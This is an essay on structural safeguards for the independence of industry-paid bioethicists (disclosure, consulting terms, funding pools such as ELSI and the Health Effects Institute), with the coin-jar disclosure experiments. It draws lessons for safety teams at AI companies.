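# Structural safeguards for ethicist independence and their lessons for AI company safety teams

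## Why the independence of paid ethicists is in doubt

Bioethics is the study of moral questions in medicine and the life sciences, such as what patients must know before they join a drug trial, or whether a laboratory may clone human embryos. Bioethicists teach and write about these questions, and they also advise hospitals, drug companies and biotechnology firms, which often pay for the advice. Since about 2000, people in the field have argued over whether anyone can trust such advice, and they have proposed or tried several safeguards. Artificial intelligence (AI) developers now pay staff to judge the dangers of their employers' products, so the argument applies to the AI industry too.

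Anyone can call themselves a bioethicist. Boyce (2001), in *And now, ethics for sale?*, found that the field required no degree or licence, and that its members included lawyers, philosophers, anthropologists and physicians. Most bioethicists are academics. Carl Elliott, a bioethicist at the University of Minnesota, wrote in the London Review of Books in 2002 that bioethicists worked for NASA and the National Institutes of Health, testified in court, and sat on institutional review boards (IRBs), the committees that under US rules must approve research on human subjects before it starts.

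A hospital asks a bioethicist to look at a difficult case, and the bioethicist advises the doctors and perhaps writes a note in the patient's chart. Laurie Zoloth, a professor of social ethics, described this as the traditional model in *Bioethicists turn critical spotlight on themselves* and contrasted it with newer requests from biotechnology and drug companies. Some of those companies hire a consultant. Boyce found fees ranging from $200 a day to contracts worth tens of thousands of dollars, and allegations that a few firms had offered stock options. Other companies appoint an ethics advisory board, made up mostly of outside members. In *Lessons on Ethical Decision Making from the Bioscience Industry*, Mackie, Taylor and colleagues (2006) studied 13 companies and found that two relied mainly on such boards, while Merck and Millennium Pharmaceuticals ran their own ethics offices.

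Companies also give money to bioethics centres. *Pharma Buys a Conscience* (Elliott, 2001) listed nine corporate supporters of the University of Pennsylvania's centre, including Pfizer and Monsanto. The sums can be large for the recipient. Cohen reported in *Ethics on the Corporate Payroll* that the Midwest Bioethics Center in Kansas City, which took in about $2 million a year in private donations, received $600,000 from the drug maker Aventis, almost all of it for a study of research integrity.

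Each of these arrangements creates a conflict of interest, meaning that a secondary interest, such as pay, could distort a professional judgement, whether or not it does. Pointing out such a conflict is therefore not an accusation. An adviser's independence depends on what the payer is able to do. Advisers are independent if they can choose questions, reach conclusions and report them without the organisation they judge being able to punish them or suppress their work.

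### Four powers of a payer

An organisation that pays for ethics advice can hold four powers over the adviser: to pay, to grant access to information, to control publication, and to dismiss. The power to pay includes choosing whom to hire and whether to stop paying.

Glenn McGee, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, resigned in October 2000 from the ethics advisory board of Advanced Cell Technology, a Massachusetts biotechnology firm, over access to information. McGee had learned that the company was cloning endangered animals and, Boyce reported, complained that it had made no systematic effort to keep the board informed. The board's chair, Ronald Green of Dartmouth College, answered that the company had convened the board to consider human embryos, not animals, but on either account the company decided what its ethicists knew.

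Companies usually control publication through confidentiality agreements. Elliott wrote in the London Review of Books that friends who advised companies assured him they had stopped unethical practices, but that their agreements kept them from giving examples. Because such agreements hide both good and bad advice, outsiders cannot tell which was given.

Elliott had seen the power to dismiss used while he served on the IRB of a psychiatric hospital. He and some other members objected to drug trials that gave placebos to severely depressed or acutely psychotic patients for up to eight weeks, although effective treatments existed. Many of the other members ran such trials for industry or worked under psychiatrists who did. The board kept approving many of the trials, and the hospital's administration eventually dissolved it and appointed a new one. Elliott gives no official reason for the change,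 so it is unclear why the hospital replaced the board.

The safeguards that bioethicists and AI companies have proposed or tried differ in which of these powers they are meant to remove.

| Safeguard | How it works | Power it is meant to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The adviser tells readers who paid | None; readers can allow for the payment |
| Consulting terms | A contract settles fees, information and publication in advance | Parts of all four, as far as the contract reaches |
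| Funding pool | A body that the payers do not control awards money collected from several payers or by a levy | Pay |
| Outside review with public reports | People outside the organisation judge it and publish their findings | Publication |
| Embedded assessor | An outside evaluator works inside a company with access close to that of its own staff | Access |
| Protected dissent | Rules let staff object or report concerns without losing their job, pay or right to speak | Dismissal |
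| Separation from the legal risk function | Ethics staff do not answer to the lawyers, compliance staff and risk managers who limit the organisation's liability | Publication, where lawyers would keep the advice confidential |

None of these gives an adviser any authority. A company can leave its ethicists perfectly free and still ignore them.

### Eli Lilly and the Hastings Center

The best-known case of a funder using its financial power involved Eli Lilly, the maker of the antidepressant Prozac, and the Hastings Center, a bioethics research institute in New York State. In early 2000 the Center's journal, the *Hastings Center Report*, published a special issue called "Prozac, Alienation, and the Self", which Elliott helped put together. Several papers expressed concern about how widely doctors were prescribing antidepressants, especially to people who were not clinically depressed.

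The paper most critical of the industry was *Good Science or Good Business?* (Healy, 2000). David Healy, a psychiatrist and historian of psychiatry at the University of Wales, pointed out that estimates of the incidence of depression had risen from 50 people per million in the 1950s to 100,000 per million. He argued that the makers of antidepressants had begun to sell psychiatric illnesses in order to sell drugs, and wrote that there were good grounds to believe Prozac could trigger suicidal thinking.

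Shortly afterwards Lilly withdrew its annual gift of $25,000 to the Center. The sum was small by the industry's standards, but it was the Center's largest annual gift from any company. According to Elliott, Lilly cited the special issue as its reason and was especially critical of Healy's article. Healy gave the same reason for the withdrawal in a letter of 15 February 2001, published on the website Pharmapolitics. Both men had written for the issue and were hardly neutral, but Boyce's news report also stated that Lilly stopped the gift in 2000, after the critical articles.

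Lilly did not suppress anything. The editors published without regard to its reaction, and no company owes a research institute a yearly donation. Lilly also seems to have attached no conditions to the money. According to the Hastings Center's *Policy on Acceptance of Gifts and Grants from Corporations and Corporate Foundations*, adopted in 2022, the Center had long accepted only unrestricted gifts. But a donor who decides each year whether to give can influence an institute without setting conditions. Elliott reports that bioethicists drew opposite lessons from the episode. Some were encouraged that the editors had held firm. Others thought the problem was that editors had to choose between scholarship and a funder at all, because over enough cases the funder would win.

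The affair also involved a second conflict of interest, on the critics' side. Healy had testified as an expert witness against Lilly in lawsuits brought by the families of patients who had killed themselves or others, and his article did not disclose this. In *Lessons in Conflict of Interest* (2005), Coyne accused Elliott and others of turning Healy into a martyr and ignoring his conflict of interest. The journal's editor told Coyne in October 2001 that it had no official disclosure policy at the time, that it would probably have added a note about Healy's role, and that the case had prompted its new policy. Coyne is right that readers should have known. Healy's conflict does not change what Lilly did, but it does mean that conflict-of-interest rules have to cover industry's opponents too.

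### Elliott's argument and the best reply

Elliott told the Lilly story in *Pharma Buys a Conscience* as part of a wider case against industry pay. He found it unseemly for ethicists to share in corporate profits, but his more serious objection was about credibility. Defenders of consulting had compared ethicists to outside accountants, who take money from the companies they audit but stay honest because they need a good reputation. Elliott replied that reputation only works where somebody can detect a bad job. If an accountant overlooks false books, another accountant can find out. Ethicists start from different religions, theories and politics, and they are free to change their minds, so nobody can reliably tell whether an argument or a fee swayed a consultant.

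Elliott then argued that payment is a problem even if it doesn't influence the ethicist. A policeman who takes money to ignore a speeding driver, and writes the ticket anyway, has still taken a bribe. Judges draw a salary, but nobody would trust them if the companies in their courtrooms paid it. Elliott thought bioethicists were in a similar position because students, journal readers and universities that appoint IRB members all assume that an ethicist has no financial stake in the matter. A company can exploit that assumption by using ethics consultants who, he wrote, "look like watchdogs but can be used like show dogs".

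The comparison with judges is the weaker part of the argument. MacDougall (2013), in *Industry Funding and Partiality in Bioethics*, objected that society agrees on the role of judges but not on that of bioethicists. Perhaps bioethicists are more like public interest lawyers, who openly take a side and can accept money from the people they represent. Elliott (2013), in *On Pharma-Funded Ethicists*, answered that conflict-of-interest rules were meant only to stop money from compromising professional duties, not to produce perfect impartiality, and that thinking of bioethicists as scholars was enough. When a reader pointed out the difference between taking a side out of conviction and taking it for pay, MacDougall granted that it mattered morally but doubted that it could support a rule. He said that people at governments and non-profits also adjust their views to advance their careers.

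However, if a paid ethicist is an advocate, as in MacDougall's comparison with lawyers, the company can no longer credibly cite the ethicist's approval as a sign that it behaved well, just as nobody treats a defence lawyer's brief as evidence that the client is innocent.

A better reply to Elliott is that ethicists may do harm by staying away, since companies will make ethical decisions with or without them. MacDonald (2003), in *Will the "Secular Priests" of Bioethics Work Among the Sinners?*, points to missionaries who went among sinners and lepers at their own peril, and argues that the fear of contagion from corporate work could itself do harm. Van Campen, Poplazarova and colleagues (2021), in *Considerations for applying bioethics norms to a biopharmaceutical industry setting*, make the practical case for ethicists' involvement. They all have experience in the industry, some of it at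 Lilly, and they describe questions that law and industry guidelines do not fully settle, such as drug shortages, research in poor countries, and trials during a pandemic.

There is some evidence that the advice does good. Sciona, a start-up that sold health and diet information based on customers' genes, relied on an outside ethics consultant, who reviewed its marketing and encouraged it to rethink selling directly to consumers. But Mackie and colleagues report this case from interviews with managers at companies they picked for their interesting ethics arrangements. Too few of those companies had evaluated their arrangements for the study to show which ones worked.

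Elliott wrote in 2002 that he had never read an industry-funded ethics article critical of the industry that funded it, but exceptions turned up. The University of Pennsylvania's centre took money from deCODE genetics to study the company's research in Iceland, and its researchers told Boyce that they were about to publish findings critical of deCODE. An angry post on Bioethics Today later cited an article, paid for by Pfizer, that condemned the industry's habit of giving gifts to doctors. The post's writer claimed that industry money had made such pointed criticism possible. A few critical papers disprove the idea that funded ethicists never criticise their funders, but we can't tell from them how many critical papers went unwritten.

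Elliott and his critics disagree less in substance than their tone suggests. Elliott objects to ethicists being paid by the organisation they judge, while his critics don't want that organisation left without advice. Both could accept an adviser who works closely with a company, as long as the company does not control the adviser's pay, information, publications or job, but such a post is difficult to create.

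### Influence without corruption

Corruption, where a consultant sells a conclusion, is probably rare. Rasmussen (2006), in *Bioethics Consultation for Pharmaceutical Corporations*, argued that a favourable opinion is not worth enough to a drug company to justify the risk of exposure. She was more troubled by what she called cherry picking. Bioethicists publish their views, so a company can find one who already agrees with it and ask for an opinion. The ethicist does nothing wrong by answering honestly, and may never learn why the company chose them.

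Rasmussen was not sure that the company had done wrong either, since forcing it to hire opponents might produce only constant disagreement. Still, the public sees only the opinion the company chose, not the range it chose from. Protecting dissent does not help, because an adviser chosen for agreeing with the company has nothing to dissent from, and disclosure helps only a little. To fix this, someone other than the company would have to choose the adviser.

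Gratitude can also influence ethicists, though more slowly. BioEdge's *Should bioethicists accept industry funding?* reports that Elliott cites research showing that doctors are more likely to prescribe a drug company's products after accepting its gifts, even when they believe the gifts have not influenced them. It is plausible that gifts affect moral reasoning in the same way, but this is an inference from research on prescribing. Ethicists may also lose their independence without any money being involved. In a later book, which Scientific American's *Reading "White Coat, Black Hat"* discusses, Elliott argued that ethicists come to like the people they advise, enjoy the prestige and want to keep their advisory role, and so grow more like their clients over time. A funding pool would not remove these influences.

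Self-censorship is the hardest to observe, because it consists of things people did not say. When a Toronto hospital withdrew a job offer to Healy, none of his would-be colleagues questioned the decision in public. Several told reporters for The Globe and Mail's *Under siege in the ivory tower* (2001) that they were afraid of losing their research funding, a fear that could have arisen without anyone threatening them. The same caution can affect which subjects a field takes up. Green, who chaired a company's ethics board himself, told Boyce there was a real risk of corporate funding dulling the field's "critical edge".

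### Safety teams at AI developers

A safety team is the group of employees, including ethics staff, who study, test for or advise on the harms an AI developer's systems may cause. At frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, safety teams test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. They also look for ways to make models behave as intended, and advise on whether and how to release them.

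An AI company pays the salaries of its safety staff and often grants them shares whose value depends on the company's success. It also decides which models and records they can examine and how much computing power they get. It can require approval before they publish, and it can dismiss them.

Most bioethicists depend less on a company than safety researchers at AI companies do. *What is Wrong with "Ethics for Sale"?* (2007) describes bioethicists employed full-time by biomedical companies as a small minority, and focuses on academics who consult on the side. An academic who loses a consulting contract loses extra income but keeps a university job, while a safety researcher who loses a job loses their whole salary and access to the unreleased models they were studying. However, an employee can see far more of the company's daily work than an outside board that meets occasionally.

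Elliott's argument needs adjusting for company safety teams. Nobody mistakes an employee for a disinterested outsider, so the assumption of independence that worried Elliott is mostly absent. It returns when a company publishes its own team's test results as evidence that a model is safe to release, because the company is then asking the public to rely on them much as investors rely on an audit. Elliott rejected the comparison with accountants for ethicists, but it fits rather better here, because whether a model can help to build a weapon is partly a question of fact, and outsiders with enough access could repeat the test.

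## Disclosure and consulting terms

The mildest safeguard lets ethicists keep taking a company's money but has them settle the terms beforehand and disclose the arrangement to their readers. The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities and the American Society of Law, Medicine & Ethics convened a task force of ten bioethicists to work out how to do this. *Bioethics Consultation in the Private Sector* (Brody, Dubler et al., 2002) presents the task force's conclusions. The two societies did not endorse them, so the advice carried only the authority of the task force's ten members.

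### What the task force advised

According to Brian (2012), in *Assessing Corporate Bioethics*, a dissertation on the ethics committees of three companies, the task force assumed that firms seeking ethics advice deserve encouragement. It therefore did not ask whether ethicists should consult for companies at all, and set out to identify the risks to a consultant's independence and objectivity and find ways to manage them.

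The task force accepted that fees carry risks but argued that ethics advice deserves pay as much as any other expertise, and that it is odd to work for a rich company for free. Brian cites Thomas Murray's argument that companies may exploit unpaid advice or dismiss it as unimportant. Laurie Zoloth, a member of the task force, pointed out in *Bioethicists turn critical spotlight on themselves* that even unpaid consultants gain access to power and secret knowledge and benefit in their careers.

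Confidentiality troubled many ethicists more than they had expected. Zoloth, speaking for herself, said that consultants now start by signing a nondisclosure form. She thought this was not so different from protecting a patient's information or holding back research results until they are ready. The comparison is a little generous to companies, because medical confidentiality protects the patient, usually the weaker party, while a nondisclosure form protects the organisation the ethicist is judging.

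Mark Frankel of the American Association for the Advancement of Science surveyed ethicists who advised biotechnology companies, and Brian reports that they listed client-imposed limits on publishing among the pitfalls. A third of them did not know whether or how the company had used their advice. In a survey of companies, however, ten of the eleven that answered said they had built the advice into company policy. Both surveys were small, with only 21 ethicists in the first, but they suggest that before starting, a consultant should negotiate the right to publish and the right to hear what the company did with the advice.

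Zoloth also wanted ethicists to disclose whom they advise and how they carry out the work. She thought future clients had a right to know, especially if the consultant had dealt with a similar drug or technology before.

The task force offered suggestions and raised issues for consideration, but Brian found that it never called any activity unacceptable, so each consultant had to decide what work to turn down. Jon Hendrix, who ran a private consulting business for two hospital systems, advised colleagues to state the limits of a job at the start so that nobody could draw them into questions they were unqualified or unprepared to answer. This protects the quality of the advice, but a rule to protect independence would have to name terms that no ethicist should sign, such as a company veto over publication.

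### The critics of the report

The report appeared in the *Hastings Center Report*, which printed a hostile commentary in the same issue. In *Who Will Watch the Watchers?*, Youngner and Arnold (2002) called the report a "how to" manual for a new guild that wanted to promote what it already did. They complained that its authors had assumed, without discussion, that well-paid consulting was good.

Youngner and Arnold also found the authors' disclosure inadequate. Eight of the ten (Brian counts seven) told readers only that they had consulted for private companies. They did not say which companies or how many, whether they were paid hundreds of dollars a year or tens of thousands, whether any of it came as stock options, or whether the money went to them personally or to their programmes. Yet the journal's written policy required authors to disclose all such ties to the editor. Youngner and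 Arnold still regarded disclosure, done properly, as the simplest and most practical remedy.

The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), an American advocacy group, surveyed the websites of 89 bioethics organisations and found a policy on outside funding and conflicts of interest on only one, that of the University of Pennsylvania's centre. Two of 53 journals had published disclosure requirements. *Science, bioethics, and the public interest* (2002), another commentary in the same issue as the task force report, argued that if the field could not prohibit conflicts of interest, strict disclosure could at least manage them.

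Jansen and Sulmasy (2003) argued in *Bioethics, Conflicts of Interest, the Limits of Transparency* that disclosure is unnecessary and sometimes destructive when readers can inspect an ethicist's premises and reasoning. They have a point, since an argument is no less valid because a drug company paid for it. But a reader who checks one argument can't see which others the company passed over when it chose its ethicist, the problem Rasmussen called cherry picking.

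Elliott thought disclosure was too weak. In *Should Journals Publish Industry-Funded Bioethics Articles?* (The Lancet, 2005), he listed Eli Lilly-funded papers on the ethics of recruiting homeless people for research, and papers on the ethics of stem-cell research funded by the biotechnology company Geron. The authors had disclosed their ties, but readers still had to wonder whether to trust them. According to BioEdge, Elliott wanted journals to keep their disclosure rules as a warning but stop publishing industry-funded bioethics, because he saw the problem as influence rather than secrecy.

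Glenn McGee, who edited a journal that Elliott had criticised, replied angrily on Bioethics Today that Elliott had listed who funded papers without reviewing the papers. This was a fair complaint, because a list of funders does not show that anyone slanted an argument. McGee added that drug companies also fund the medical schools that employ most bioethicists, including Elliott. A journal that banned industry money would therefore have to decide how indirect the funding must be to be allowed.

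Brian describes a 2008 study by Sharp and colleagues, who reviewed 15 years of major bioethics journals and found that only 5 of 460 research reports acknowledged industry funding. They concluded that there was no evidence of industry taking over the field. Critics answered that the study covered only empirical research, a small part of what bioethicists publish, and that it relied on voluntary disclosures. A low count of voluntary disclosures may mean that few authors took industry money or that few mentioned it.

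### MacDougall's defence of industry funding

The argument resumed when McGee, while editing a major bioethics journal, accepted a paid post as president for ethics and strategic initiatives at CellTex, a Houston company that sold stem-cell therapies. MacDougall used the case to argue against funding restrictions in general. He compared bioethicists to lawyers, and he argued that a rule against industry money settles by regulation whether bioethicists should be impartial at all, which they are still debating. Some openly believe that the field should side with the poor and vulnerable. If so, MacDougall thought, the other side deserves a representative too, since bioethicists could go too far and neglect industry's employees or the patients its drugs help.

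MacDougall also doubted that money explains much. He mentioned Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist who seemed adept at finding companies that already supported his agenda.

Elliott replied sarcastically, noting that the drug industry had paid $19.8 billion in federal penalties over twenty years. He pointed out that public interest lawyers defend people who can't afford a lawyer, whereas multinational companies can. Evans (2013), in *Being and Becoming Compromised*, distinguished between being partial and being compromised. IEET's *Corruption in a Bioethics Free-For-All* argued that the comparison with lawyers is incomplete because bioethicists also help to make policy, and so act partly as lawmakers.

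MacDougall's argument is strongest against outright bans and much weaker against disclosure, because only bans exclude people from the debate. If an ethicist is a representative, then, as with a lawyer who names the client in court, readers need to know whom the ethicist represents.

### An experiment with jars of coins

Disclosure might also make the advice itself worse. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this possibility. Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the experiment in full.

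The 147 participants were students at Carnegie Mellon University. Some were estimators, who had to guess the value of the coins in six jars and saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. The others were advisers, who could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. For each jar, an adviser wrote down a suggested value, which the experimenter passed to an estimator.

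An estimator earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, and 50 cents less for each further 50 cents of error. One group of advisers earned money on the same scale, so their interests matched those of the estimators. The remaining advisers had a conflict of interest, because they earned more the further the estimator guessed above the true value, up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 too high. In one of the two conflicted groups, the estimator read in large bold type, directly under the suggestion, that the adviser profited from high guesses. In the other group the estimator read nothing about it. (The payments applied to one round, which the experimenters picked at random at the end.)

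Advisers also privately recorded what they thought each jar was worth, with a bonus for accuracy, so Cain could measure how far their advice differed from what they believed. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Average per jar | No conflict | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
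| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration. Estimators who read the warning moved about $2.50 further from the advice, but the advice had risen by $4. They made larger errors and earned about a fifth less than estimators who didn't know about the conflict, although the difference in earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

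Cain acknowledged a flaw in the design. Students tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the true value. After disclosure, the average guess was almost exactly right, and the errors grew only because individual guesses missed by more in both directions.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore therefore ran a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four rounds and, in the later rounds, learned what the previous house had sold for. The houses had sold for between $175,000 and just over $200,000. On average, advisers suggested about $204,000 when they had no conflict, $236,137 when they had an undisclosed conflict, and about $255,394 when the estimator knew about the conflict. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that estimators again earned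 less when they knew about the conflict.

There are two likely explanations. Advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, or they may feel freer to mislead people who "have been warned", which psychologists call moral licensing. The evidence for licensing is stronger. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both explanations, and Loewenstein and colleagues report that participants judged deliberately misleading advice to be less unethical if a disclosure came first. When advisers expected a discount, many of those who changed their advice exaggerated more, but a smaller group toned it down for fear of looking too obviously biased.

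### Later studies

Disclosing a conflict of interest can also pressure people to follow the advice. In experiments that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, participants chose between two die rolls for prizes, one worth more than twice as much as the other on average. Some advisers gained only if the participant picked the worse roll. Among participants who received bad advice from such an adviser, 52 percent followed it when they did not know about the conflict, and 81 percent did when the adviser disclosed it. Those told of the conflict trusted the advice less but felt awkward refusing it, since that would now look like an accusation. The pressure eased when they learned of the conflict privately from someone other than the adviser, when they decided out of the adviser's sight, or when they had time to think.

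Other researchers got better results from disclosure. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, review three such studies. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers had a reputation to protect and their audience received feedback. Church and Kuang found the same when the audience could punish bad advice, and Sah found it when advisers worked under a strong norm of putting clients first.

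Cain and Banker object that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to detect. Koch and Schmidt, for instance, gave advisers a very narrow range for the true value, so feedback often exposed anyone who went outside it. Real advisers mostly work on ambiguous cases, where they can believe their own biased advice. Cain was defending his own earlier work, but Church and Kuang had conceded much the same point. In their experiment, punishment always fell on a bad adviser, whereas outside the laboratory it is often hard to tell bias from bad luck.

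Competition between advisers may partly replace disclosure. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran another experiment with coin jars and concluded that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse, and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. A second opinion also helped in one of the studies by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, but only when people received both opinions at once and knew which adviser had the conflict, and when the conflicted advice was clearly biased.

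The participants were students guessing for small sums, not ethicists, so we can't infer from the experiments how much a disclosed fee changes a paper on stem cells. But they show that it is unsafe to assume disclosure does no harm, and Moore concluded in *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy* that the effort should go into removing conflicts.

### What AI safety staff could disclose

Anyone who reads a paper by an AI company's safety team already knows who pays the authors. According to Cain's dissertation, readers also need a way to estimate how much the conflict of interest has affected the advice, and a way to correct for it. Knowing the employer's name isn't enough to do either, but knowing other facts might be.

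Shares in the company are the obvious thing to disclose. Youngner and Arnold's questions to the task force would suit AI researchers well: how much do they hold, in what form, and can they sell it? A disclosure statement with the answers would show whether the people who judged a model safe to release stood to gain from its release. It would be most useful for comparing individuals, such as a researcher who has sold every share and one whose shares are worth many years' salary. But if nearly everyone on the team holds shares, the same statement would appear under every paper, and readers would soon skip it. Disclosure could also lead to moral licensing, if staff came to feel that the statement had discharged their duty.

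Readers would learn more from a statement of which managers or lawyers had to approve the paper and whether they asked for changes to the findings. It could also mention any contract that forbids the authors to criticise the company, even after they leave. These facts matter for independence because they concern the employer's power to suppress a conclusion.

The most informative disclosure would be a record of rejected findings. Suppose a safety team submits twenty papers in a year and the company blocks eight, all of them unfavourable. The twelve published papers would mislead readers as a group, even if each one was honest. A yearly count of papers submitted, delayed and refused would let readers adjust for this, which statements about salaries or shares do not. However, the company would be counting its own refusals, and the count would miss papers that researchers never submitted because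 they expected a refusal. If teams registered their studies with an outside body before starting them, that body could identify more of the missing papers.

Consulting terms are harder to apply to safety teams, because a researcher who refuses to give the company a veto over publication may have to give up the job. Researchers in high demand could perhaps negotiate a right to publish, but junior employees probably could not, so the company would have to grant that right to the whole team.

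How much disclosure helps will also depend on the kind of claim. If outsiders can repeat a test, reporting a false figure could ruin a safety team's reputation. These conditions are close to those in which Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure worked. But if the team reports that the remaining risk is acceptable, nobody can prove that its members slanted their judgement, and a reader who knows exactly what their shares are worth still won't know how far to discount that judgement.

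## Funding pools that separate the payer from the ethicist

A funding pool is meant to remove the conflict of interest that disclosure only reports, by preventing payers from choosing who receives their money. If the Hastings Center had been funded by grants from a pool, Eli Lilly could have stopped contributing to the pool, but it could not have cut the Center's funding specifically.

Ethicists have rarely been funded through pools. American genetics has had something close to one since 1990, although the organisation the ethicists study also manages it. Two other long-running pools fund research on car exhaust and trials that compare rival drugs, and the results could hurt the payers' business. Although neither funds ethicists, both are useful precedents because their researchers face the same pressure as an ethicist whose client may not like the answer.

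### How a pool works

Suppose ten drug companies jointly fund research on the ethics of drug trials. If payment is voluntary, a company that dislikes a paper can leave, and the people running the pool will know that when they award the next grant. A law that fixes each company's contribution removes this threat, and a pledge to contribute for several years weakens it.

Someone must also decide which questions the pool will fund, and a company that cannot choose the researchers can still influence the research by keeping a subject off the list. If the pool funds only work on consent forms, it will not produce a paper on drug prices, however independent the scholars are.

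Scholars then apply, and reviewers choose among them. This step addresses Rasmussen's concern about cherry-picking, since the company no longer chooses the ethicist. It works only if the reviewers have no ties to the payers and the payers cannot add their own selection criteria.

The pool's rules determine who owns the scholars' results and whether anyone can delay or stop publication. The safest rule requires the pool to publish every study it funds. This also restrains the pool's managers, who might otherwise suppress an awkward paper to please the payers.

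Finally, a company that supplies half the money has influence even without a vote, because its departure could close the pool. A pool is safer with many payers, or with enough in reserve to finish paying the grants it has promised.

### The Human Genome Project's ethics budget

The Human Genome Project, which mapped and sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003, spent part of its budget on studying its ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI). James Watson, who ran the project at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), announced the plan at a press conference in October 1988. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) traces the programme from there. The NIH's genome centre began by giving ELSI 3 percent of its budget and raised this to 5 percent in 1991. The Department of Energy, the project's other American sponsor, gave 3 percent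 after Senator Al Gore pressed one of its officials at a hearing. In 1993 Congress passed a law requiring the NIH share to be at least 5 percent.

Because the share is fixed, the ethics budget grows with the science budget. It rose from $1.57 million in 1990 to $23.5 million in 2023, according to the National Human Genome Research Institute's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024). The institute, formerly the genome centre, spent 71 percent of the 2023 money on research and training that scholars proposed themselves. Another 22 percent went to centres and other projects that the institute initiated.

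The institute cannot respond to an unwelcome paper by cutting total funding below 5 percent. But it still runs the programme and sets its priorities, so the organisation under study influences what the scholars study, which led to a public quarrel in 1996.

At the time a working group of outside experts, chaired by the law professor Lori Andrews, advised the programme, set up task forces and drafted policy options. Early that year Francis Collins, who had succeeded Watson, vetoed the group's plan for an anthology on behavioural genetics. Andrews resigned in February. She complained that the genome centre was interfering with the group's budget and position statements, and that Collins had added a genome scientist as a voting member without asking the group. Collins denied stopping anyone from expressing an opinion, but said there had to be "some limits to its autonomy" because the group was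 not a free-standing commission.

Collins and the Department of Energy then commissioned an outside review. The reviewers found the group's mandate too broad for one body, and recommended that one committee oversee the grants and another, in the office of the health secretary, work on policy. The remaining members resigned, and by 1997 the group no longer existed. The advisory groups that followed mostly reviewed grants and suggested priorities.

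Dolan and colleagues say that Collins may have got rid of a group that had its own agenda, or that the group's policy work may simply have moved to other committees, several of which the government set up in the next few years. They don't choose between these readings, but they add that few of those committees were truly independent of the NIH. Either way, the law did not help Andrews, because the money it guaranteed was for ethics grants, while the two agencies paid for the working group out of their administrative budgets.

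### Did ELSI change anything?

By the end of the 1999 budget year the two agencies had spent about $76 million on ELSI, and critics complained that the spending had produced much scholarship but little policy. A committee of the House of Representatives had already made this criticism in 1992, when it recommended a separate advisory commission. In 2005 the institute's own advisers reported that a grants programme inside the government had no legal means of presenting specific policy recommendations effectively to Congress or the president.

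Some people suspected that Watson had wanted it that way. Andrews reported hearing Watson say he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". This is second-hand, from someone who had resigned in protest, and Watson may have been joking. *Grand Challenges in Global Health*, a paper on a later ethics programme, quotes a milder remark from Watson, that ELSI "kept us from being attacked".

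Bioethicists feared that the money would draw scholars towards the uses of genetic information and away from the question of whether the project itself was wise. A review in 2000 did find few legal, philosophical or sociological studies among the grants. Troy Duster, the sociologist who stood in for Andrews, thought the division of money was absurd and asked why it should not be 50:50.

The programme's defenders reply by pointing to its results. Its scholarship on privacy and discrimination added to the pressure for the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, and its research on balancing privacy with scientific use helped shape the NIH's rules on sharing genomic data. ELSI findings also informed a government committee's report on gene patents, which was part of the evidence in the 2013 case where the Supreme Court ruled that nobody can patent a naturally occurring gene.

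The defenders also have an interest. The institute is praising its own programme, and Dolan works at a centre that the programme funds. Many others also campaigned for the 2008 law. The patent case is the most persuasive, because the ruling overturned accepted practice and went against a commercial interest. Even so, the research mattered only because a committee with access to policymakers took it up.

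The working group had offered a more direct way to influence policy. In 1992 its task force on insurance sent recommendations to the White House, which put them into its health reform bill. The bill failed, but a 1996 law stopped insurers from treating a genetic risk as a pre-existing condition in someone who was not ill. Dolan and colleagues think it would be a mistake to demand a policy result from every grant, and would prefer that agencies outside the NIH make policy. The critics were right that grants alone give scholars no power, which is a reason to keep funding the research and add a body that must respond to it.

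### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute in Boston studies what air pollution does to people, and the American government and the vehicle industry share its costs. A 1977 law required vehicle makers to test the health effects of their emissions, and the institute's *Building Trusted Science To Inform Often Controversial Decisions* describes the result as "dueling, defensive science". The head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the chief executives of the car companies agreed there had to be a better way and launched the institute in 1980.

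By 1986 the EPA was sharing the cost of the Health Effects Institute with 24 car and engine manufacturers, according to *Air Quality Standards* (1986), a review by the GAO, Congress's auditors. The EPA and the industry typically pay similar amounts towards the institute's core work. The EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) lists the agency's grant for 2015–2020 as $25 million. If the industry matched it, the core budget was about $10 million a year.

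An independent board governs the institute. One committee of outside scientists selects and oversees the studies. A second committee, which has no part in choosing them, reviews the results. The institute publishes the second committee's comments alongside the findings, whether or not they suit the sponsors.

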